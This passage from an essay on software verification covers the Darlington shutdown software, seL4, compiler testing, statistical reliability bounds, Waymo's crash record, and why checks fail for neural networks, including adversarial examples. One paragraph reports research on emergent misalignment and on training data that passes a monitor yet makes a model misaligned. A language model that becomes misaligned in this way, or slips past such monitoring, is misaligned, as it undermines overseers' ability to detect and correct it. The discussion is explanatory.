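In the late 1980s a Canadian regulator had to judge critical software that nobody had designed for checking. Ontario Hydro, the province's electricity company, had nearly finished the Darlington nuclear station, which had two independent systems whose only purpose was to shut the reactor down if measurements such as its power went out of range. Hardwired logic had traditionally made that decision, and Darlington was the first station in Canada to use software instead. Bill Kelly, an engineer who worked on the verification, says in his talk *Parnas Tables* that the two systems had about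 7,000 lines of Fortran and 13,000 lines of Pascal.

The regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, had no experience with such software. Kurt Asmis explains in *Inspection of Safety Critical Software* that the board can expect a containment building that passes a test at 1.15 times its design pressure to hold at every lower pressure, but that the board could not draw a similar conclusion from software tests. The board also did not know how software was likely to fail or how to measure its reliability. The Darlington software had passed extensive tests, but many of its design documents did not exist, and the board rejected an earlier attempt to verify it.

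The board asked Parnas for advice. *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) describes the method he proposed. Engineers from Ontario Hydro and the reactor's manufacturer wrote mathematically precise tables of the required behaviour. A team of analysts went through the code and wrote a table for each subprogram, giving its outputs only in terms of its inputs. A separate team compared the two sets of tables and investigated every difference. The engineers then took the regulator through the results at a meeting with an independent moderator.

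For example, suppose a subprogram doubles a reading, adds one, and orders a shutdown if the result is more than 9. Its table has two rows: "reading above 4, shut down" and "reading of 4 or less, keep running". The table leaves out the doubling and adding, which are only steps toward the answer. If the required table orders a shutdown at 4 or above, comparing the two tables reveals a disagreement at exactly 4, a value a tester might never try. Analysts can also check a table by itself to make sure its rows cover every case without overlapping.

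The analysts did almost all of this by hand. A file with 34 lines of executable code needed about 21 pages of tables, and the complete set filled 24 thick binders. Kelly worked 60 to 70 hours a week on it for a year. He estimates that the station was costing about $1.8 million a day in interest, so an $18 million verification cost only as much as ten days' interest, provided it did not delay the licence. Wassyng and colleagues write that the delay in getting approval was extremely costly.

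In 1990 the board was satisfied that the systems would work safely and granted a provisional licence, but it barred any change to them and gave Ontario Hydro a fixed number of years to redesign the software. Anyone who altered the original would have had to repeat most of the verification to find out whether it was still safe. Changes can introduce serious defects. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) cites a count of 242 medical-device recalls due to faulty software between 1992 and 1998. In 192 of them, programmers introduced the defect while maintaining the software.

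For the redesign, engineers listed the changes they thought likely and confined each to a single module. They had every subprogram read all its inputs first, then calculate, then set its outputs, because values that change halfway through a calculation make proofs much harder. They also proved results for ranges of constants, so that later engineers could adjust a constant within its range without a new proof. Lawford and Wassyng report in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems* (2012) that one of the two new systems had 60 modules and 40,000 lines of code, including comments. The designs had more than 200 functional blocks. The engineers verified about 70% of these with a program that checks mathematical proofs, and the rest with careful manual arguments. They could rerun the automated proofs overnight after any change, but they also repeated all the automated work by hand, since a fault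 in the tools could have hidden a fault in the software.

This time the board agreed to the development process beforehand and, after the work was finished, picked samples to examine in detail instead of checking everything itself. The developers could not predict which parts it would choose.

Participants disagree about what the first verification achieved. Kelly concluded that the company had spent more than $30 million without increasing safety, and that the process left out real issues such as the compiler and the timing. Lawford and Wassyng answer that any formal method would have been difficult to apply to finished software. The two views are compatible. The original software may well have been safe before the verification, but neither the company nor the board had adequate grounds for saying so, and Kelly accepts that engineers have to demonstrate correctness as well as achieve it.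 In terms of the four-step argument, the analysts supplied those grounds afterwards, for 20,000 lines of code, at very great expense. The redesigned software did the same job and cost much less to check again after a change. So how far engineers can analyse a system depends on how they build it as well as on what it has to do.

### A kernel with a machine-checked proof

The seL4 team designed its kernel from the start to be proved correct. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a kernel of 8,700 lines of C code and a proof of its correctness that a computer checked step by step.

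They described the kernel at three levels: a specification of what each operation does, a more detailed version with the data structures and algorithms, and the C code. They then proved that each lower level does only what the level above it allows, so they can study many questions about the kernel using the specification, which is far simpler than the code.

Most of the work on the seL4 proof went into invariants, conditions that are true before and after every operation, like the limits on the remainder in the Pentium's division circuit. The team proved more than 150 of them, including one that every reference the kernel might use leads to a real object of the right kind. As with the Pentium, showing that every step preserves the invariants means no one has to check the states one by one.

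The proof ran to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, nine of them spent on general tools and libraries. Designing and writing the kernel took only 2.2 person-years. The team expected a similar proof for another kernel to take about six. Before verification of the C code started in earnest, students' projects and work on a version for another processor had revealed 16 defects in it, and the proof revealed another 144. Many were simple typing errors, but some could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure.

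As at Darlington, the effort a change required depended on how much of the design it touched. The team took a day to add an operation that combined several existing ones, and less than a week to adjust the proof. Another change, a temporary permission that lets one program reply to another, affected less than 5% of the code. But it contradicted assumptions throughout the kernel, and redoing the proof took about a person-year.

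Klein and colleagues write that they can "predict precisely how the kernel will behave in every possible situation". That is very nearly the definition of analysability, and the kernel is many times longer than any program Parnas had seen proved by 1985. His objection about specifications still applies, and the team accept that their proof does not guarantee that the kernel does what its users expect. The proof also assumes that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code work correctly. It leaves out the code that starts the kernel, so Trustworthy Systems, the group that maintains the proof, counts 7,500 of the 8,700 lines as verified.

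### What the proofs missed

A compiler translates code in a language such as C into instructions that a processor executes, and a faulty compiler can turn correct code into an incorrect program. Engineers can check the compiler's output instead of assuming that the compiler is correct. Regehr's *Finding Wrong-Code Bugs in the Wild* describes later work on seL4 in which researchers translated both the C code and the compiled instructions into logic and proved that the instructions do only what the C code allows.

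Alternatively, they can prove the compiler itself correct. Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France did this with CompCert. They proved that if CompCert successfully compiles a C program, and the program never does anything the C standard leaves undefined, the compiled code behaves as the source program requires. In 2009 Leroy estimated that the project had taken three person-years and about 42,000 lines, three-quarters of them proof.

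Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and ten other compilers. Their program, Csmith, generated random but valid C programs. They compiled each one with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning. For example, one widely distributed version of GCC produced a program that treated 1 as greater than 255.

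They found six silent errors in CompCert, all in an early stage of translation that the proof did not cover. In two other cases, CompCert produced an instruction containing a number too large for the space available. The proof had not ruled this out because its description of the processor omitted the size limit, though another tool caught the bad instructions. They searched for about six years of processor time and found no errors in the proved stages that rearrange code to make it faster, where all the other compilers had faults. Leroy later extended the proof to cover more of the early stage.

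In the same experiments, GCC's own tests executed 75.13% of its lines, and adding the random programs raised this coverage only to 75.58%. Yet the random programs revealed bugs that the compilers' standard tests had missed. Executing a line, even many times, is therefore weak evidence that it works with other data.

Testing can still make software much more reliable. Regehr, a member of Yang's team, later ran a million random programs through each of two newer versions of CompCert and found no errors. But GCC failed only once in the first million and not at all in the second, after its developers had spent years fixing the faults that such programs expose. The version of Csmith that Yang and colleagues described did not generate programs with text handling, floating-point arithmetic or several other common features, so these results don't show how the compilers handle programs that use them.

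In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for similar gaps in three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the unproved code that connected the proved part to the operating system and network, three were in the specifications and two were in the verification tools. They found no bugs in the proved protocols. The evidence from CompCert is similar. In both cases, proof removed the faults it covered, and those that remained were in the surrounding code and assumptions, so engineers should concentrate their tests there.

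An outage in July 2024 involved an unchecked assumption of this kind in software without a full proof. The security company CrowdStrike sent a new data file to Windows computers running its Falcon program, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. Falcon had passed the company's tests and Microsoft's certification, but new data files did not go through the same process. One part of Falcon was written to receive a list of 21 values, but another part supplied only 20. No earlier data file had caused the program to read the twenty-first value. The new file did, so Falcon read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic check had approved the file because the check was also written for 21 values. CISA's *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2025), a report by the US cybersecurity agency and three defence and intelligence bodies, cites an estimate of $15 billion in losses.

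The fault was in the code, and the data exposed it. The testers had run the code only on files that did not trigger the fault. A proof like seL4's covers every input that another program can send, including malicious ones, so a similar proof of this code could not have succeeded until someone added a check on the length of the list.

### AI-written proofs and code that nobody has understood

Proof has remained rare largely because it takes so much work, which AI systems are now reducing. A language model can write a program together with a proof, and the proof checker applies the same rules whoever wrote it. In September 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a test with about 12,500 formal specifications. General-purpose models produced a program and an acceptable proof for 82% of the specifications in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which works with the Rust language, and 27% in Lean. Proving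 short programs is far easier than proving a kernel, but models have become much better at formal proof since that test.

If an AI model did the proving, people would mainly need to check the specification. Writing the specification is a small share of the work, but a mistake in it would invalidate the rest. The top-level specification of seL4 took about four person-months, compared with 20 person-years for the proof. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list, and the model proves that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, so the developer has to notice that the output should also contain the same items as the input. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, adds that people relying on proved software still need to know whether the models behind the proof apply to their situation, and how much doubt remains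 about the tools.

Most software has no such proof. According to CISA and its co-authors, manufacturers build software much faster than they can learn what it will do in normal, abnormal and hostile conditions. They call this the "software understanding gap" and blame it on decades of investing more in producing software than in understanding it. They give the example of twelve F-22 fighters flying from Hawaii to Japan in 2007. As the aircraft crossed the International Date Line, an on-board computer crashed, and navigation, fuel and communication systems failed. Operators of critical systems have to rely on suppliers' statements about their development practices, lists of software components and monitoring, which the agencies consider useful but insufficient.

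The report is a call for government action and funding, and its examples vary in strength. The F-22 failure fits the diagnosis well, but the ransomware attack that halted a major American fuel pipeline in 2021 fits poorly, since the attackers got in with a stolen password. Still, NASA's *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2026) treats the problem as directly relevant to the agency's missions. Sandia National Laboratories' *The National Need for Software Understanding* (2025) reports a workshop at which the vast majority of experts thought tools for understanding software could become 10 to 100 times better, or more, and that many of the obstacles were not technical. This was a poll of people who work on the problem, not a measurement, but they evidently thought ordinary software could be analysed.

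AI-written code could widen the gap quickly. Someone can accept a model's program without forming any idea of how it works, which they would have to do to write it by hand. Bloomfield says a team builds up "epistemic debt" when its software gains abilities but the team doesn't gain the understanding needed to correct and maintain it.

A program that nobody has understood may still be possible to understand. A program that a language model writes in an ordinary programming language has statements, modules and decisions like any other. Engineers can trace it to requirements, measure coverage, draw tables of its behaviour or try to prove it correct. Step 3 of the four-step argument concerns systems that allow no grounds for saying what they will do, and code does not become such a system merely because nobody has read it. The Darlington software was in much the same position in 1987, and a large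 team made it understandable. A company that skips this work has made a decision about money and time, and it can answer for that decision even if it cannot explain the code.

Time may be the harder limit. The Darlington analysts could finish because the software did not change while they worked, and the regulator then barred changes to it. If a model rewrites a program every day, each version may be fully analysable and yet be replaced before anyone has analysed it. Automated proofs that engineers can rerun overnight would help, provided the specification changes more slowly than the code.

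## What testing and operating records can show without looking inside

Engineers who cannot analyse a program in time can still run it and count its failures. Under step 2 of the four-step argument, enough operating evidence is grounds for saying what a system will do, and some philosophers argue that trust requires only a reliable record. The amount of evidence needed depends mainly on how rare failures must be. If a system may fail once a year, three years without a failure is reasonable evidence that it meets that limit. If it may fail only once in a hundred thousand years, no practical test can show that it does.

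### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails at random, at an average rate of *r* per hour that never changes. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is *e*⁻ʳᵗ, and a system with a higher failure rate has a smaller chance. A tester who accepts a 5% risk of passing a system this bad sets

*e*⁻ʳᵗ = 0.05, so *t* = (ln 20)/*r* ≈ 3/*r*.

To claim a failure rate of at most *r* with 95% confidence, the tester needs about 3/*r* hours of testing without a failure. For a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, that is 30,000 hours, which ten copies running day and night complete in about four months. For 10⁻⁹ per hour, it is 3 billion hours. For 99% confidence, the tester needs 4.6/*r* hours without a failure. If the system fails once during the test, the tester needs about 4.7/*r* hours in total for 95% confidence.

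"95% confidence" here means that a system with a failure rate of *r* or worse would pass the test at most one time in twenty. The probability that a particular system's failure rate is below *r* also depends on how likely that was before the test.

The 10⁻⁹ figure comes from civil aviation, where it is the usual limit for catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that it is less extreme than it looks. A system that only just met it would still have about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

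In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated the testing time for a slightly stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. The middle column below gives their figures for the average time until one failure. The last column gives the zero-failure bound, which is three times as long.

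| Copies on test | Average wait for one failure | Failure-free time for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years | 3.4 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years | 342,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years | 34,200 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 342 years |

Software that acts only when something calls on it, such as a reactor's shutdown program, is easier to test because only the number of demands matters, not the hours between them. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) says that 30,000 demands without a failure are needed to claim, with 95% confidence, that the program fails less than once in 10,000 demands. At one simulated demand a minute, that takes three weeks.

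Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and agreed that cheap, fast computers had made much longer tests of this kind possible. But these tests rely on a simulator, which may not behave like the real plant, and on a program that marks each answer right or wrong, which may itself be wrong. Requirements had also risen. The shutdown system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, and a later British design needed 10⁻⁹, which would take 3 billion simulated demands to show. They added that they had never set a fixed limit on what anyone could show, although other writers often credited them with one of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect.

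### Why debugging and extra versions do not close the gap

Developers fix the faults they find, so the program at the end of a test should be better than its average record suggests. Reliability growth models estimate how much better by fitting a curve to the intervals between failures. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target. At ten inputs a second, the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure. For five other programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

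Faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Those that remain are rarer, so each takes longer to find and makes less difference when it is removed. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of testing a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total running time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which most reliability growth models leave out.

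Separate teams can also write several versions of a program from one specification, and let the versions vote. If each of three versions fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, the probability of such a failure is about 10⁻⁸ per hour, and testers need to measure only the much higher failure rate of each version. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the probability of a system failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred.

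John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in 1986, using 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed on about 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Versions can fail together because different programmers make similar mistakes, and even when they don't, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is hard, that each version independently has an even chance of failing on a hard input, and that no version fails on an easy one. Each version then fails once in 2,000 inputs, so if failures were independent across all inputs, a given pair would fail together once in 4 million. The pair actually fails together once in 4,000.

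*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini) reports clear evidence that extra versions give some increase in reliability over a single version. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) cites a later analysis of Knight and Leveson's data, which put the improvement from three voting versions at between five and nine times. That improvement is useful, but even a factor of nine makes little difference to a shortfall of 10,000 times or more.

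Directly measuring the dependence between versions takes as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers would probably see no joint failure in 100 years of running them. If they concluded that the versions were independent, they would estimate the system's failure rate at about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, roughly 300 times too low.

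### What an update or a new environment does to the claim

The zero-failure bound holds only if the software stays the same, the test inputs occur as often as they will in use, and somebody notices every failure.

Failures are hard to notice. If testers overlook half of them at random, a clean record of *t* hours only supports an upper bound of 6/*t* on the failure rate, twice the usual figure. Testers also have to know what the right output is, which is a particular problem with language models because they may answer the same question differently each time.

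An update breaks the first condition. Suppose 1,000 copies of a program run continuously and the developers release a new version every 30 days. Each version accumulates 720,000 hours, so even a failure-free record supports a failure rate no lower than about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and only on the day that version is retired. The developers can count hours from earlier versions if they show that the change cannot affect the function in question, but they have to look inside the program to show this.

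Daniels and Tudor insist that fixing a failure also restarts the count. If one program runs for 10,000 hours without failing, and another fails ten times in the same time and has all ten faults repaired, neither has any known faults at the end of the test. But the second is much more likely to fail in the next 10,000 hours.

A record can mislead even when nobody changes the program. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, enough for the 10⁻⁴ claim, and it will fail the next day. Running a million copies for an hour each would not reveal the fault either, unless that hour fell on 29 February. In a real case, the Ariane 5 rocket was lost on its maiden flight in 1996. Its navigation software had worked on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster,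 and a number became too large for the space available.

Ladkin and Littlewood therefore require the future inputs to follow exactly the same distribution as the recorded ones. They give the example of a program with a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job. The manufacturer's records would contain no such failures, but a new customer whose equipment occasionally sent the input that switches the mode on would see them regularly. The distributions need not be identical, however. If no input is more than twice as common in the new use as in the old, the chance of failure per input at most doubles. This limit no longer holds if the new use includes inputs that never occurred in the old one.

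Testers may not know which conditions matter. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who told assessors that some software did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

A learned component may fail more often in a new environment because the conditions it handles badly are more common there. Suppose a camera system fails once in a million hours in dry weather and once in a thousand in rain. It fails about once in 90,000 hours in a city where it rains 1% of the time, and about once in 5,000 where it rains 20% of the time. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose keeping a separate record for each situation and weighting it by how often that situation occurs. They tried this on a network that detects people and vehicles in road scenes, and found weak spots and gaps in the data that a single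 pooled rate had hidden. The method still depends on choosing the right situations to separate.

Daniels and Tudor go further and call the constant-rate model fundamentally flawed for most software. Their examples are good reasons to distrust an impressive record, but they don't show that the bound is too strict, because a program with a hidden date fault needs more than 3/*r* hours of evidence.

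### Adding what engineers knew beforehand

Testers usually know something about a program beforehand, which may include that an experienced team wrote it or that part of it has been proved correct. Bayesian methods let them combine this knowledge with the observed record. Testers start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. They multiply each probability by the chance that a system with that rate would have produced the record, then rescale the results to add up to one. The rescaled results are the revised probabilities of the failure rates.

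Littlewood and Strigini use a family of priors with two numbers, *a* and *b*, which act roughly like a record of *a* failures in *b* hours. After *t*₀ hours of testing without a failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is

((*b* + *t*₀)/(*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))ᵃ.

Their version of complete ignorance has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which gives *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure then has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. If the engineers instead begin with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1,000,000, they give the system an even chance of lasting a million hours before they test it. A test of 1,000 hours without failures raises that only to 1,001,000 hours, so almost all of the engineers' confidence comes from the prior.

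The prior therefore needs good evidence, and a development method's past successes provide only a little. If a method has succeeded on all of *n* earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the estimated chance that it succeeds on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the estimated chance of failure on the next is still one in twelve, even if the new project closely resembles the old ones.

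Proof can contribute more, because it is evidence about whether the program has any faults. Suppose that after a proof and several reviews, engineers think there is a 90% chance that a program has no dangerous fault, and a 10% chance that it has one that causes a failure every 10,000 hours on average. After 30,000 hours without a failure, the probability that the program is free of dangerous faults rises above 99%. But if the possible fault causes a failure only once in 10 million hours, the same test leaves the probability at about 90%. A long record without failures is good evidence against faults that cause frequent failures, but engineers still have to rely on analysis for faults that very rarely cause one.

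Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that combining sources of evidence could support somewhat stronger reliability claims, but not claims of failure rates near 10⁻⁹ per hour. In 2011 they wanted more emphasis on evidence that a program might be perfect, and complained that nobody systematically recorded how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

### Why aircraft are safer than testing could have shown

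According to *design for validation*, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority had certified the Airbus A320, but its head of avionics admitted that the authority could not fully verify the aircraft's software. The aviation software standard then in force set no numerical target for software errors, because the people who wrote it did not trust the available methods of estimating them. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that regulators demanded a very low failure probability and, because nobody could demonstrate it, accepted a method that was not sufficient.

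Yet the aircraft turned out to be very safe. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (Bishop, 2013), Peter Bishop, a researcher at City University London, assumes that testing alone can show, at best, that each critical system has a dangerous failure rate of no more than 10⁻⁴ per hour. With 100 critical systems per aircraft and 50 million flight hours a year, that rate would allow 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual number of airliner accidents was about 40 a year, including those caused by pilots.

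Bishop's explanation is partly that many software failures do no harm, because a backup or the pilot takes over, and partly that a design fault, unlike wear, can be removed from every aircraft once it is found. If each failure leads to a successful repair with probability *p*, a fault causes 1/*p* failures on average before it is removed. If there are *N* dangerous faults, and any one failure leads to an accident with probability *q*, the expected number of accidents over the life of the fleet is at most *Nq*/*p*. This bound holds whatever the failure rate, provided that the fleet is grounded during each repair.

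Bishop assumes one dangerous fault, with a one in ten chance of repair after each failure and a one in a thousand chance that a failure causes an accident. The fault then causes an average of ten failures and 0.01 accidents. If the aircraft keep flying during a three-month repair, the average rises to 0.021 accidents over some 16 million hours, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, compared with 10⁻⁷ per hour without repairs.

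Bishop's model explains persuasively how a fleet can end up much safer than its tests could show, but it is weaker as a reason to approve a new system. The result is proportional to the number of dangerous faults, and Bishop assumes that thorough testing and analysis have left only one. Bishop also assumes that repairs introduce no new faults. Early passengers face more risk than later ones, and Bishop acknowledges that regulators do not currently accept this kind of argument.

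The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show how relying on testing and operating records can fail. In each crash, a sensor failed and a flight-control function then repeatedly pushed the nose down, as its requirements specified. The pilots could not recover the aircraft. The fleet kept flying after the first crash, in October 2018, and the second happened less than five months later.

Daniels and Tudor report that in nearly 30 years, with about 27,000 jets now flying, no airliner has been destroyed in passenger service because software developed to the aviation standard failed to meet its requirements. They think this shows that the standard works, and that engineers should concentrate on requirements and formal proof. Tudor's company sells tools for such proof. But their evidence for judging software by how people developed it is itself an operating record. It applies to systems similar to those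 already flying and provides little evidence about a system with a new kind of component.

### What the driverless-car record covers

Driverless cars rely heavily on learned components and now have a large public record. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the zero-failure bound to driverless cars. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed more than twelve years to cover that distance.

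Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. That is nearly the distance RAND calculated for a fleet with no deaths. But in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Waymo was not to blame, but its comparisons include every crash its cars are in, whoever caused it, so the death counts and the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

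Less severe crashes are common enough for a proper comparison. The table gives approximate crash counts, calculated from Waymo's published rates and reductions, alongside the number expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,020 | 180 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 440 | 80 |
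| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance, even for the smallest count, three serious crashes. A fleet that averaged nine over this distance would rarely have as few as three, and nine would be about 85% below the human figure.

The numbers come from the company, but outsiders can check them against crash reports that the government requires. Waymo's researchers used the same methods in a peer-reviewed paper covering 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, published in July 2026, covered about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports its result as 1.28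 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for people. Results may differ between cities. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception, although Waymo's figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there.

Two objections make little difference to the finding that Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The first is that Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have about 74% fewer. The second is that empty cars have fewer people in them to hurt. Airbag crashes are also down by 82%, and airbags open whether or not anyone is inside. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California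 carry no passenger.

A more serious limitation is that Waymo's software has changed repeatedly. The company pools the miles from all its releases because splitting them would leave too few for each. The record is therefore strong evidence that the company has so far produced safe releases, but weaker evidence that the current release is safe. Each new release has to pass a separate set of checks, and Waymo does not use the pooled record to approve it.

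Deaths are still too rare to compare. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, and the company says it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful result. It also leaves motorways out of its comparison for lack of miles, and the cities it covers get hardly any snow. Waymo's cars have had about 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag opened, against 13 expected, but the difference is too small to rule out chance.

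A fault that struck the whole fleet at once would be even harder to assess from mileage. If a faulty update made thousands of cars ignore red lights on the same morning, they would all fail for the same reason, as identical channels in a nuclear plant can. Hundreds of millions of miles driven on earlier releases would be almost no help in estimating the chance of such a failure.

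## Which checks stop working for learned components

One round of retraining may alter every weight in a learned component, so its developers can rarely show that an update did not affect a particular function and that the function's earlier record therefore still counts. Developers of an ordinary program can often show this from the code that changed. Most of the other checks that engineers use on circuits and software also fail for trained networks, or establish much less. The reasons differ from check to check, and a network that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images illustrates most of them.

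### Specifications, parts and coverage

Engineers first need something to check the network against. "Report every pedestrian in view" is easy to write, but nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixel brightness, which is the main reason for training a network instead of writing a program. Developers use images labelled by people as a substitute for a specification, but the labels give the right answer only for those images. The Darlington analysts compared a table of what the code did with a table of what it had to do, and nobody can write the second table for the pedestrian network. Developers can still write partial requirements, for example that the network must not miss a pedestrian because the image was dimmed slightly, and researchers can sometimes prove that a network meets one.

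Aviation developers also trace every line of code to a requirement. They can do this for the short, ordinary program that runs a network, but not for the network's weights. Training might set a weight to 0.0127 because that value helped to reduce the average loss, but no requirement accounts for it. A reviewer therefore can't tell whether the weight is needed or does something nobody asked for. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying networks for aircraft, describes the mismatch between data-driven development and standards such as DO-178C as a recurring challenge in aviation.

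A neural network consists of many copies of a few simple units, much like the cells of an adder. In this respect it looks easier to check than ordinary software, because engineers can check that a unit multiplies and adds correctly and apply the result to every copy. But the copies have different weights, and the weights determine whether the network recognises a person on crutches. No unit comes with a description, such as "reports whether the door is closed", that a reviewer could check separately and then rely on.

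Exhaustive testing is impossible. The pedestrian network keeps nothing in memory between images, so testers don't have to consider sequences. But the number of possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels for each colour, has more than 362,000 digits.

Coverage is easy to achieve and shows very little. Running the network on a single image executes practically every statement in the program, because each unit does the same calculation whatever the image shows. Testers can instead treat each unit as a decision. A common type of unit outputs its sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise, so it is either on or off. A handful of images might achieve full coverage of 1,000 such units by switching each one both on and off, but they would test only a handful of the units' joint patterns of on and off. There are up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, of these patterns, and the network can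 compute a different formula in each.

Repairing a learned component can also damage behaviour that was correct. Suppose the network misses people carrying umbrellas. In conventional software, a programmer would correct the faulty module and retest it. The network's developers add images of umbrellas and train it again, which may shift the weights that helped it detect cyclists. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a side effect in language models called emergent misalignment, in which further training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Screening the data does not reliably prevent this, since Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, found that training data can pass a monitor and still make a model misaligned.

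### Why continuity does not prevent surprises

Most networks are continuous, because multiplication and addition are continuous and the fixed function that each unit applies to its sum usually is too. They still contain many hidden surprises despite passing Parnas's test, largely because an image supplies so many inputs.

Consider a unit that receives every value in a 224 by 224 colour image. Each pixel has three values, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the unit has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. Suppose that its weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. Someone now raises each input that has a positive weight by 0.004 and lowers each input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Every change pushes the sum in the same direction, so it grows by

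0.004 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 6.

A step of 0.004 is about 1/255, the smallest difference an ordinary image file records, so a person would not notice it. But many such steps can together shift the sum by 6, which may be larger than everything else in it. Many image networks connect each early unit to only a small patch of the image, but small changes can still add up across the layers.

Random noise has almost no such effect. If each input moves up or down by 0.004 at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the sum typically moves by about 0.004 × 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 0.016, nearly 400 times less. A tester could therefore add random noise to a million images and still miss a failure that a deliberate search finds immediately.

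The interpolation bound for analog circuits still holds here, but it is useless because nobody could test a grid of points in 150,528 dimensions. This unit also has an *L* of about 1,500 when all the inputs can change together, and later layers may increase it. A classifier's scores are continuous, but it picks the label with the highest score, so the label jumps wherever the two highest scores cross. The circuit that shuts down a reactor at 7.5 V also has a jump, but its designer chose that voltage.

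Researchers call inputs altered in this way adversarial examples. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had already found them when Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the explanation above. For *n* inputs, an average weight of size *m* and a change of *ε* in each input, the sum shifts by *εmn*, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single change gets any bigger. They also devised a quick way to make the examples. Training uses calculus to find how the loss depends on each weight. The attacker finds how it depends on each input instead, then moves every input by *ε* in the direction that increases the loss:

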